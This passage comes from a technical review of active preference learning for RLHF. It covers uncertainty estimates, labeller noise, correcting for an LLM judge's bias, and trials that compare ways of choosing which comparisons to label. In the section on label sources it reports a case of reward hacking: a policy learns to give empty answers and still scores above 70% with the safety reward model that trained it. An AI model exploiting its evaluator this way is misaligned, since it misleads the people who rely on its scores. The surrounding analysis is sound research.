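This problem is more serious with some features than with others. Robotics researchers, including Bıyık and Sadigh, often judge a method by how closely the learned weights align with the true ones. Wilde and colleagues tested how well this alignment predicts behaviour in new driving situations. The loss in new situations had a correlation of only 0.28 with alignment but 0.92 with the loss in the original situation, so learning to drive well in one situation usually carried over to others. For the delivery robot, neither measure predicted performance on new routes, because knowing the penalties for the areas along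 one route doesn't help the robot on a route through different areas.

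## Biased labels and unreliable uncertainty estimates

Every selection rule so far relies on a model of how labellers answer, usually Bradley–Terry, and on an estimate of how much is still unknown about the reward. If either is wrong, the rule can use the budget on labels that provide little information, or on labels that move the estimate of θ away from its true value.

### Uncertainty that labels can remove

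A developer might be unable to predict a label because θ is still poorly known. More labels reduce this epistemic uncertainty. The label might also be unpredictable because labellers are inconsistent or evenly split. This aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the developer knew θ exactly.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, separate the two with a standard formula for the information a label provides about θ:

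information = H(label) − E[H(label | θ)]

H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. Suppose a developer has many reward models that all fit the labels so far. For one pair of responses, every model predicts a 50% chance that the first response wins. For another, half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% in both cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. For the first pair, all of that uncertainty is noise, and a label provides no information about θ. For the second, only 0.47 bits are noise, so a label provides 0.53 bits of information. Uncertainty sampling uses only the average prediction, so it gives both pairs the same priority for labeling.

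### When labellers do not follow the model

Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that 10% of the time they aren't paying attention and pick at random. The chance that they pick the first response is 0.05 + 0.9σ(xᵀθ). A label on a tied pair provides 81% of the information that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. This falls to 44% when the margin xᵀθ is 3, and to 10% when it is 5. A developer who trusts the formula will therefore overvalue pairs with large margins.

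Disagreement between labellers causes a different problem. Suppose 70% of labellers like long answers and 30% dislike them just as much, with weights of 2 and −2 on length. The Bradley–Terry model fits only one weight. When two responses differ in length by one unit, 65% of labels favour the longer one, which implies a weight of 0.63. When they differ by two units, 69% do, which implies a weight of 0.41. The fitted weight therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose. Collecting more labels shrinks the confidence ellipsoid, but around a value that would have been different if the developer had chosen other pairs. If the labellers were split equally, the labels on pairs that differed only in length would also split equally, and the model would give length a weight of zero, as if the labellers were indifferent to it.

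Adaptive selection tends to produce training data unlike the cases where the model will be used. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) argues that this bias is closely tied to having a wrong model. If one θ fit every pair, unusual pairs would be as useful as typical ones for estimating it.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) divides prediction error when the model is wrong into misspecification bias, estimation bias and a term for how much the design amplifies errors. To illustrate amplification, suppose something outside the model shifts the log-odds of every label by 0.1. The fitted weight on a feature is then off by 0.5 if the responses in each pair differ by 0.2 units of that feature, but by only 0.05 if they differ by 2 units. The paper proposes a rule for selecting data that are representative and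 informative and that keep amplification low. The rule did better than standard Bayesian design when the model was wrong.

### A negative result with ensembles

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested active selection on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. They made several copies of a language model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned all of its layers. To make the copies differ more, they trained each one on its own random half of the labels, counting each label twice.

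Gleave and Irving tested four rules for choosing comparisons: random choice, uncertainty sampling, the largest variance between the copies' predicted probabilities, and Thompson sampling, which used one randomly drawn copy for each choice. Each rule could choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of 92,858. For each choice, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one that the rule ranked highest. Over five runs, no rule led to significantly more accurate predictions on held-out comparisons than random choice.

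They think uncertainty sampling failed because the noise in the labels varies widely between pairs and is often large enough to mask the reducible uncertainty. The variance rule should have avoided this, since the variance across the ensemble is zero when all copies predict 50%. To find out why it did not help, they replaced the human labellers with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability of every label. They then checked whether the ensemble's variance was high on the pairs where its predictions were furthest from the true probabilities. The rank correlation between variance and error was only 0.25 with three copies and at most 0.36 with 42.

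Gleave and Irving suspect that the copies were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues had trained their reward predictors from scratch in an earlier test, which Gleave and Irving count as a success on about three quarters of the tasks.

The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error can be small by chance even when its variance is large. Suppose errors are normally distributed and their true variance differs between pairs by a typical factor of 2.7. Even perfect variance estimates would then have a rank correlation below 0.5 with the size of the errors. The experiment also covered only one task and a fixed pool of summaries, and it measured the reward model's accuracy without training a policy.

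### Ensembles that share errors

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provided more direct evidence that a shared starting point causes shared errors. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. But when one picked the best of many responses, models from other pretraining runs gave its picks much lower scores than models from the same run did.

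They also used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries. At the largest size, the chosen summaries beat those of the original policy 90% of the time when the five models came from different pretraining runs, and 87.3% when they came from the same run. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time.

Separate pretraining did not remove every shared error. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of those in the preference data. The ensemble did not prevent this, because its members all scored answers with lists higher.

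Suppose each model's error has a shared part with variance 1 and an individual part with variance 0.25. The average of five models then has an error variance of 1.05, but the variance between the models is only about 0.25. Adding more models doesn't reveal the shared error, because all the models make it. If we selected comparisons by disagreement, we would therefore rarely ask labellers about lists. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test selection rules, but they warn that other uncertainty estimates, including dropout and epistemic neural networks, may also miss shared errors far from the training data.

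### Features that change during training

If the developer retrains the whole network, the feature vectors change, and an information matrix computed from the old vectors no longer applies. Suppose a network starts with a single feature for tone, and every warm response that people have judged was also flattering. Further training then splits tone into warmth and flattery. The old labels only provide information about the sum of the two weights, but the old matrix still implies that the effect of tone is well known. Recomputing every comparison vector from the stored text solves this problem, although the new matrix still treats the current features as certain.

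Keeping the features fixed avoids these changes but requires a network that already represents what labellers care about. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways to estimate reward uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on top of fixed features, an ensemble that adjusts all layers, dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer, which uses the same uncertainty formula as the optimal designs. No method was best in every setting. The language model's size and earlier training mattered most. Methods with fixed features worked much better on language models already trained as reward models than on general-purpose ones. Gains from larger models levelled off, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration but did not test whether better estimates lead to better choices of labels.

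Newer methods need less computation to represent many possible reward models. Zhou and Biyik restrict the uncertainty to a small subspace of the network's parameters and update it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more labels than four common alternatives and ran much faster. It doesn't represent uncertainty outside the subspace, so it could still be overconfident there.

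*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) attaches 100 small networks to one language model. Each network's trained output is added to the output of a fixed random network, so the predictions still differ where labels are scarce. With online training, this approach needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The labels came from a simulator that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when labels don't follow that model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses an epistemic neural network to choose comparisons. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a different selection rule in online DPO and found little or no benefit.

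### Selection can expose a judge's bias

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because their labels are cheap, but these judges have systematic biases, such as favouring the response that comes first. A developer can check a judge against human labels on a random sample and find that its errors cancel out. Du and colleagues show that these errors may stop cancelling out once the developer selects which pairs to label.

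Let δᵢ be the judge's probability of preferring the first response in comparison i, minus the human probability. The effect on the fitted reward depends on

b = Σᵢ dᵢδᵢxᵢ

where dᵢ is again the share of labels on comparison i. If b is zero, the bias does not move the estimate of θ. Otherwise the estimate converges to a wrong value, however many labels the developer collects.

In one of their examples, people are evenly split on every pair, so the true weight of the only feature is 0, but the judge picks the first response 60% of the time. The pool has three types of comparison, with x = 3, 2 and −1, which make up 10%, 20% and 70% of a random sample. In that sample the bias cancels:

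b = 0.1 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.7 × 1) = 0

If the developer instead selects the three types equally often, b is 0.13 and the fitted weight converges to about 0.115. Randomly swapping the order of the responses would remove this bias, but it would not correct for a judge that prefers long answers, because swapping does not change the answers' lengths.

### Subtracting what the bias could explain

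Du and colleagues' solution, Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design (NAOD), estimates the bias and the reward together. Statisticians call a quantity that has to be estimated but is not of interest in itself a nuisance parameter. Here the nuisance parameters α measure how strongly the judge responds to a set of bias features g, such as the difference in length. The judge prefers the first response with probability

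q = σ(xᵀθ + gᵀα)

while people follow the usual Bradley–Terry model without the second term. The information matrix for θ and α together has these blocks:

M_θθ = κH + Σᵢ dᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ

M_θα = Σᵢ dᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)xᵢgᵢᵀ

M_αα = Σᵢ dᵢqᵢ(1 − qᵢ)gᵢgᵢᵀ

Here κ is the number of human labels per judge label, and H is the average information in one human label. The adjusted information matrix for the reward is

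M_adj = M_θθ − M_θα M_αα⁻¹ M_θαᵀ

The subtracted term is the apparent information about the reward that the judge's bias could explain equally well. NAOD minimises trace(W M_adj⁻¹), the policy-weighted criterion with M_adj in place of the unadjusted matrix. The block M_θα also gives the rate at which b changes with α, so comparisons that make bias and reward hard to tell apart also make the estimate of θ more sensitive to bias.

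We can describe an example from one of their proofs in terms of thoroughness and length. The reward depends only on thoroughness, but the judge may also favour length. In the first type of comparison, one response is 4 units more thorough and 2 units longer than the other. In the second, one response is 2 units more thorough but 4 units shorter. If the weights on thoroughness (θ) and length (α) are both close to zero, a label of the first type seems to provide 4 units of information about θ, and a label of the second type only 1. A design that ignores bias therefore uses only the first type. But all of those labels measure the same combination, 4θ + 2α, so we can't tell from them whether the judge favours thoroughness or length. After adjusting for the unknown length bias, the information each label provides about θ is 4 − 2²/1 = 0.

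NAOD puts two thirds of the labels on the first type and one third on the second, which gives 2.8 units of adjusted information per judge label. A human label gives 2.5 units in this example. With one human label for every ten judge labels, expected policy regret is about 12 times as high under the design that ignores bias.

Also ignoring bias in the final fit is even worse. Du and colleagues simulated a biased judge, using 3,840 judge labels and 3,840 human labels, and varied the number of bias features in the model. The table gives policy regret multiplied by the number of judge labels.

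| Bias features in the model | Predicted regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 27.56 |
| The correct one | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| The correct one and an unnecessary one | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Enough to represent any bias | 4.00 | 4.02 |

The model without bias features has the lowest predicted regret and by far the highest actual regret. At the other extreme, a model that allows every possible bias can't get any information from the judge's labels, because bias could explain all of them.

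### A poor bias model can reverse the ranking

The developer has to learn the bias features from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. With m such comparisons and n new judge labels, Du and colleagues show that the expected regret is approximately

Φ/n + C/m

Φ is the criterion that NAOD minimises, up to a constant factor. C measures how much errors in the learned bias features affect the policy, and it also depends on which comparisons the developer selects. NAOD does not account for C, so it can choose a design with lower Φ but higher total regret.

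The test used 960 judge labels and 960 human labels. When the correct bias features were known, scaled regret (regret multiplied by 960) was 0.44 with NAOD and 1.16 with the policy-weighted design, which ignores bias when selecting comparisons. When the features were learned from only 240 earlier comparisons, NAOD's scaled regret was 1.59 higher than the other design's. The two were about equal with 960 earlier comparisons, and NAOD's was 0.45 lower with 1,920. Both designs used the same learned features and the same final fit, so the reversal came from the choice of comparisons.

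### Regret on Chatbot Arena

In their test on Chatbot Arena votes, Du and colleagues used 17 language models as judges. They collected 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and averaged the results over 15 random splits of the data. All selection rules used the same final fit, which accounted for judge bias.

| Selection rule | Estimated regret (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| New human labels only | 18.25 |
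| Entropy (uncertainty sampling) | 13.42 |
| No new labels | 8.86 |
| Random | 4.88 |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring bias (target-information) | 2.81 |
| D-optimal | 2.45 |
| NAOD | 1.99 |

Entropy sampling led to higher regret than collecting no new labels. It selects pairs whose labels are hard to predict, whether or not those labels would reduce uncertainty about θ.

Policy weighting alone may have done worse than plain D-optimality partly because it ignores bias. Knowing which reward errors matter is less useful if the design overestimates how much the labels will reduce them. In the direction where bias and reward were hardest to separate, bias could explain an average of 70% of the apparent information about the reward under policy weighting alone, compared with 29% under NAOD. D-optimality also ignores bias, but it spreads labels over all directions of θ, which may have helped to separate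 reward from bias.

NAOD had 19% lower regret than D-optimality and did better in 12 of the 15 splits. Its advantage was largest when labels were scarce. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human labels, D-optimality was slightly ahead, but within the margin of error. NAOD's gain over the policy-weighted design that ignored bias was largest for judges whose bias was hard to separate from the reward, such as the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. There was almost no gain with the 70-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions.

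These budgets exclude the 8,575 comparisons, each with both human and judge labels, from which Du and colleagues learned the bias features. That is almost 17 times the largest number of human labels they then bought. The human votes on those comparisons also determined the reference reward used to measure regret, so a developer who had them could have fitted that reward without buying more labels. NAOD would be more useful if a bias model learned on one set of prompts also worked on new prompts with few human labels, but this test did not examine that.

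## Selection rules compared in language model training

A fair trial of a selection rule keeps the language model, the candidate pairs, the number of labels and the training method the same, and changes only how the developer picks the pairs. Such trials since 2024 have produced conflicting results on whether careful selection beats random choice. Much of the conflict arises because some test the reward model and others test the policy.

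### D-optimal pairs for a reward model

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight ways of choosing which pairs of responses to label, including random choice. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, with responses from three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, and each rule picked 125 to 1,000 of about 20,000 candidate pairs. An existing reward model labelled the pairs in place of people. After each round they retrained a small neural network that predicts reward from fixed text embeddings.

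Their version of D-optimality uses the network's last hidden layer as the feature vector and includes the noise factor p(1 − p), with p taken from the previous round's model. Because searching all possible batches would take far too long, they score each pair as greedy selection does, but with the information matrix of the whole pool, and take the highest-scoring pairs. This score ignores overlap between the chosen pairs, which may be one reason smaller batches worked better in their tests.

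The competing rules included uncertainty sampling, choosing the largest predicted reward difference, a determinant without the noise factor, and BatchBALD, which estimates information gain with a Bayesian network. Shen and colleagues tested how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a new prompt and how good its top choice was. Over five runs, D-optimality did best on both measures and varied less than the other rules. They show the gains as learning curves and give no single figure for the labels saved. D-optimality did less well in Zhao and Jun's trial, which used human labels from the same dataset.

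Labels were also more useful when the two responses in a pair answered different prompts. Such pairs vary more in their features, and there are millions of them in each round. Uncertainty sampling gained the most from these pairs. The drawback is that a labeller has to judge whether one answer suits its question better than another answer suits a different question.

### Looking for confident mistakes

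In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) trained policies with DPO and picked the pairs for which the current policy implied the largest reward difference, hoping to catch confident mistakes. This is nearly the reverse of uncertainty sampling. They also tested picking prompts by entropy, meaning how varied the model's answers to a prompt are, and a combination of the two rules.

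The experiments used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to complete film reviews and a Pythia model with 805 million to summarise Reddit posts. Each round selected 128 pairs to label from 2,048 or 4,000 candidates. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, against the initial model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit.

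| Task and number of labels | Random | Entropy | Largest implied difference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The implied-difference rule's largest gain over random choice was 6 points of win rate, with 256 labels on reviews. By interpolation, random choice would have needed about 450 labels to reach the same win rate. The rule can't help in the first round, when every implied difference is still zero.

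Picking confident predictions should help only when many of them are wrong. Averaged over labellers, the gradient (a − p)x equals (p\* − p)x, where p\* is the true probability that labellers prefer the first response and p is the model's prediction. If p is 0.95 and p\* is 0.05, the error p\* − p has size 0.9, whereas it can be at most 0.5 when p is 0.5. If p and p\* are both 0.95, the average gradient is zero.

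A later trial in *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) fits this account. The rule of Muldrew and colleagues did well with Gemma-2B, but with Llama-2-7B it helped in the first round and ended up worse than random choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that as the implied reward became more accurate, large differences in it increasingly marked pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

Lin and colleagues' own rule is close to greedy D-optimality without the noise factor. It represents a response by the gradient of the response's implied reward with respect to the model's weights, rather than by a hidden layer, so the features depend on the model being trained. A full gradient has one entry per weight, so they use only LoRA gradients, which cover a small set of added weights, and compress them to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scale each gradient to unit norm, because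 a response's length would otherwise affect its chance of selection.

In each round, the latest model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and each rule chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. The tasks were Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, and the models were Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. A reward model trained on human preferences provided the labels and scored the final answers. The gradient rule generally led to higher average rewards than random choice, though Lin and colleagues again show the gains as curves. In one case, the methods ended at about the same level. APO, the widest-interval rule of Das and colleagues, differed in more than its selection rule because it ran without fresh responses from the updated models.

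They also fine-tuned two versions of Gemma-2B on separate sets of examples, then trained each version on each of three preference datasets. One dataset produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. A preference dataset that works well for one policy may therefore work badly for another, even when both started from the same model.

### A trial that favours random choice

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested the combined rule, which picks prompts by entropy and then pairs by implied difference, on four newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 each served as the judge. Each result is an average over three runs, and win rates compare the trained model with the same model before preference training.

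Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With Qwen2.5-7B and the full GPT-5 as judge, for instance, random choice reached 54.7% and the combined rule reached 49.0%, so active selection left the policy no better than it started. One cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with the combined rule and 9 seconds with random choice.

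The paper suggests that active selection may at least prevent training from collapsing. With Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points under random choice with two of the judges, but hardly changed under the combined rule. In one case on general instructions, however, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points under the combined rule and none under random choice. With three runs each, a single collapsed run can produce differences of this size.

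These results may reflect how models have changed since Muldrew and colleagues' trial. The paper's explanation is that newer models need little steering and any random sample of their own responses is already varied enough. The number of labels may also matter, since Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768, a point at which a few well-chosen labels can still make a difference.

Similar names in these trials can refer to different rules. *CoAct* (2026) credits its preference certainty baseline to Muldrew and colleagues, but the baseline picks the pairs with the lowest certainty, whereas their rule picks those with the highest. In the trial of Shen and colleagues, entropy means uncertainty about which response wins, not variety in the model's answers. A poor result for "entropy" in one trial is therefore little evidence against a rule of the same name in another.

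### Prompts with clear winners

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) choose prompts instead of pairs. For each prompt, they generate five responses, use a reward model to predict the preference probability p for every pair, and calculate the variance of these probabilities. The variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?", because the responses are nearly all alike, and high for "How to hack a computer?", because they range from instructions to refusals.

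Every pair counts in both orders, so the average of p is 1/2, and the variance simplifies to

Var(p) = 1/4 − E[p(1 − p)]

Choosing prompts with high preference variance is therefore the same as choosing those with the lowest average noise factor, where each label provides the least information for a given x. Responses with very different rewards usually differ more in their features, so longer comparison vectors may make up for some of this lost information.

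Guo and colleagues justify the rule by proving that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Prompts with almost no variance therefore contribute almost nothing to the training step. The bound is weak, since cutting the variance to an eighth only halves it. It is also only an upper limit, so high variance doesn't guarantee a large or useful gradient.

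The main test compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest variance. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, and from Chatbot Arena. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, models trained on the highest-variance half beat those trained on the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points after a correction for answer length. The test saved no labels, because the same reward model had already scored every response, and the responses it scored highest and lowest became the training pairs.

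In a second test, training on 10% of UltraFeedback led to a higher win rate (37.0%) than training on the full dataset did at its best (36.5%). This shows that the full dataset was largely redundant, but not that selecting for high variance helped, because there was no comparison with a random 10%. Guo and colleagues call the labels in this test human annotations, but according to *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the UltraFeedback pipeline gets its quality scores from a judge model.

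### Better labels or better answers?

A selection rule can also improve a policy by putting better answers into the training data, whatever the labels reveal about people's preferences. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show why. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come from independent distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

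π(y | q) ∝ π_ref(y | q) [π_w(y | q)/π_l(y | q)]^(1/β)

When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, this reduces to π_w. DPO then teaches the model to imitate the chosen responses, and the model cannot do better than they do.

They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to rank five responses per prompt. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length, for the UltraFeedback prompts. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7%.

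| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by up to 10.7 points, while varying the rejected one changed it by at most 2.9 points. In a further test with identical chosen responses, a wider quality gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Even training on the two worst responses doubled the initial win rate.

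When Pan and colleagues kept the best responses as the chosen ones and drew the rejected ones from the current policy, DPO reached 37.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same chosen responses, which uses no comparisons during training, reached 35.8%.

The *ActiveUltraFeedback* trial shows how strongly answer quality can affect a comparison of selection rules. Thirty open models from 12 families answered each prompt, and each rule picked one pair of answers per prompt. A language model acted as the judge. The researchers then trained a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO on each rule's dataset, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model each time. The table gives the gains over that starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

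| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two likely winners (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| A likely best and a likely worst response (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always one large and one small Qwen model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. DeltaQwen, which led to the best policy, assumes without any labels that the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than the one from a model with 0.6 billion. Its advantage must therefore come from the answers themselves, and part of the gain from the other two gap-seeking rules probably does too. DeltaQwen did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO.

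Double Thompson sampling finds good responses but compares them with others that are almost as good, and the policy improved less than it did with random pairs. Pan and colleagues found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses hardly matters, which seems to conflict with this result, but their formula accounts for both. When the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, π_w and π_l, are nearly the same, their ratio is close to 1 and the policy hardly changes. Once the distributions are clearly different, making the rejected responses even worse adds little.

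### Does a more accurate reward model lead to a better policy?

In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* trial, uncertainty-seeking selection produced a reward model at least as good as random selection did, but a worse policy. Across all nine selection rules, the rank correlation between reward model gains and policy gains is only about 0.2, though it rises to about 0.7 without DeltaQwen. The policies learned directly from the preference pairs, not from the reward models, so the low correlation shows that the same pairs can be good for training a reward model and bad for training a policy, or the reverse. It doesn't show how well a policy trained with each reward model would have done.

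*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tests whether more accurate reward models lead to better policies, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They generally did, but policies trained on reward models of similar accuracy could have very different regret. Accuracy and policy quality were more strongly related when the reward model only picked the best of several responses (best-of-n sampling) than when PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trained the policy on it. The paper attributes this difference to best-of-n sampling being more stable and staying closer to the initial policy.

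*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar split. Its scores strongly predicted how well 113 reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model lineage. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap".

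One reason for the gap is that accuracy counts every pair equally, although mistakes among the losing responses affect the policy less. With eight responses to a prompt, a reward model that reverses the order of the five worst is only 64% accurate, while one that swaps the best two is 96% accurate.

Another reason is that researchers may measure accuracy on unrepresentative data. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Accuracy on a public benchmark can be misleading if its prompts and responses are very different from these, which is the coverage problem again.

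Accuracy also ignores the size of reward differences. *RewardBench 2* reports that the same paper found that training depends on both accuracy and how much a reward model's scores vary among the policy's responses to a prompt. Suppose two equally likely responses have true rewards of 1 and 0, but fitted rewards of 0.01 and 0. The order is right, so accuracy is perfect. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the fitted reward prefers the better response at odds of only 1.1 to 1, instead of 22,000 to 1. The gradient that pushes the policy towards the better response is also 100 times smaller. A lower β would solve this if the reward model shrank all differences equally, but not if it shrank them only on some prompts.

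Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, went furthest in using human judgments to test the link between reward-model quality and language-model performance. They ran the full training process with different reward models and had users of a crowdsourcing platform compare the resulting language models. They used the votes to work out which of 12 measures of reward-model quality, across 12 domains, best predict which language models people prefer.

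The reward models in these studies differ in many ways besides the choice of labels, including their size and the language model they started from. A correlation between accuracy and policy quality therefore can't show how much a policy would improve if the developer made the reward model more accurate by choosing better pairs and changed nothing else.

### Who provides the labels and the scores

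None of the six trials with a random baseline asked people to label the selected pairs.

| Trial | Source of labels | Source of final scores | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model | Same reward model | Reward model, including its best of 500 |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Policy |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward model | Same reward model | Policy |
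| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Reward models or GPT-5 | Same judge, plus benchmarks | Policy |
| Guo and colleagues (main test) | Reward model | Benchmarks with a language model as judge | Policy |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Language model | Benchmarks | Both |

Using the same judge for labels and scores can hide serious failures. In one run in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Gemma-2B learned from a safety reward model called Beaver. After 500 steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but the trained policy's win rate under Beaver was still above 70%. A selection rule that helps the policy exploit the judge's mistakes faster would look better by this measure.

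Automated labels also make near ties easier to rank than they would be with human labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the response with the higher average score is always labeled as preferred, so one label is enough to rank a pair. If people follow the Bradley–Terry model and the two rewards differ by 0.1, they prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time, and identifying it with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 labels. Trials with consistent judges can therefore overstate the value of rules that select close pairs.

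Some trials use human labels, including those by Zhao and Jun, by Han and colleagues, and by Du and colleagues on Chatbot Arena. They reuse existing judgments, so a rule can choose only among pairs that people have already labelled, which don't include the new policy's responses. PILAF samples from the current policy, but its labels came from a reward model.

No trial here compares the policies that D-optimality, the policy-weighted criterion and value of information produce from the same human labelling budget. Shen and colleagues tested D-optimality on reward models only. Lin and colleagues trained policies with a similar rule but did not weight errors by policy regret. Han and colleagues weighted errors this way, but compared their design with using the first pairs in the dataset. The language models in the six trials had at most 8 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues note that selection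 rules tend to perform more alike on larger models, so the gains may shrink further at the scale of current commercial systems.

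## Collecting data to catch rare, serious errors

Most of these trials score a policy by its average reward or its win rate. A policy can do well on both and still give a few users answers that could kill them. Choosing comparisons to lower average regret can make these safety-critical errors more likely, because it moves labels away from features that matter only in rare cases.

### A hazard in the second weight

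In the two-comparison example, suppose the second feature is how clearly a response warns against dangerous drug combinations, instead of tone. The numbers stay the same, so W = diag(81, 1). The second entry, 1, is an average over all prompts. If warnings vary only on the one prompt in 1,000 that is about drugs, the entry for those prompts is 1,000, and the weighted risk on them is 81/λ + 9,000/(1 − λ).

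| Design | Variance of the warning weight | Weighted risk, all prompts | Weighted risk, drug prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-weighted | 36 | 144 | 36,108 |
| D-optimal | 18 | 180 | 18,162 |
| A-optimal | 12 | 336 | 12,324 |
| E-optimal | 10 | 820 | 10,810 |

The policy-weighted design has the lowest risk on average, but on drug prompts its risk is more than three times that of the E-optimal design. It would still be the right choice if the reward measured the harm accurately and the errors in θ were small, but neither condition tends to hold when the harm is severe.

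Comparisons are a poor way to measure how bad a severe harm is. At a margin of 10, only about one label in 22,000 would favour the worse response, and at a margin of 200 practically none would. A few hundred labels are therefore too few to distinguish a serious mistake from a catastrophe.

The quadratic formula behind W can fail when an error reverses the order of two ordinary responses, and it fails much worse when one of them is very harmful. Suppose a safe and a harmful response are equally likely under the reference policy, the safe one is better by 20, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the harmful response about two times in a billion, so W gives almost no weight to errors in this reward difference. If the fitted difference is too low by 25, the formula predicts a regret of 0.0000006, but the actual regret is 19.8.

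E-optimality minimizes the variance of the worst-estimated direction of θ, and G-optimality minimizes the largest prediction variance in a chosen set of comparisons. Neither takes harm into account. E-optimality gives warnings nine tenths of the labels only because they are hard to measure. If the hazard depended on the first feature instead, that feature would still get only one tenth. G-optimality limits the prediction variance to 2 for the available comparisons, in which warnings differ by a third of a unit. If the trained policy produces a response whose warnings differ by 3 units, the variance is 162.

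Both criteria fail if the features do not represent the hazard. Two responses that differ only in whether they include the warning have the same feature vector, so x = 0 and the predicted reward difference has zero variance. The developer appears certain that the responses are equally good.

If a feature represents the hazard but no pair in the pool differs in that feature, the information matrix M is not invertible. Adding λI, as in greedy selection, makes it invertible but leaves a variance of 1/λ in that feature's direction under every design. This variance is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, so all designs are equally good under E-optimality. The hazard has no effect on a G-optimal design for predictions within the pool.

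### What a question about a hazard is worth

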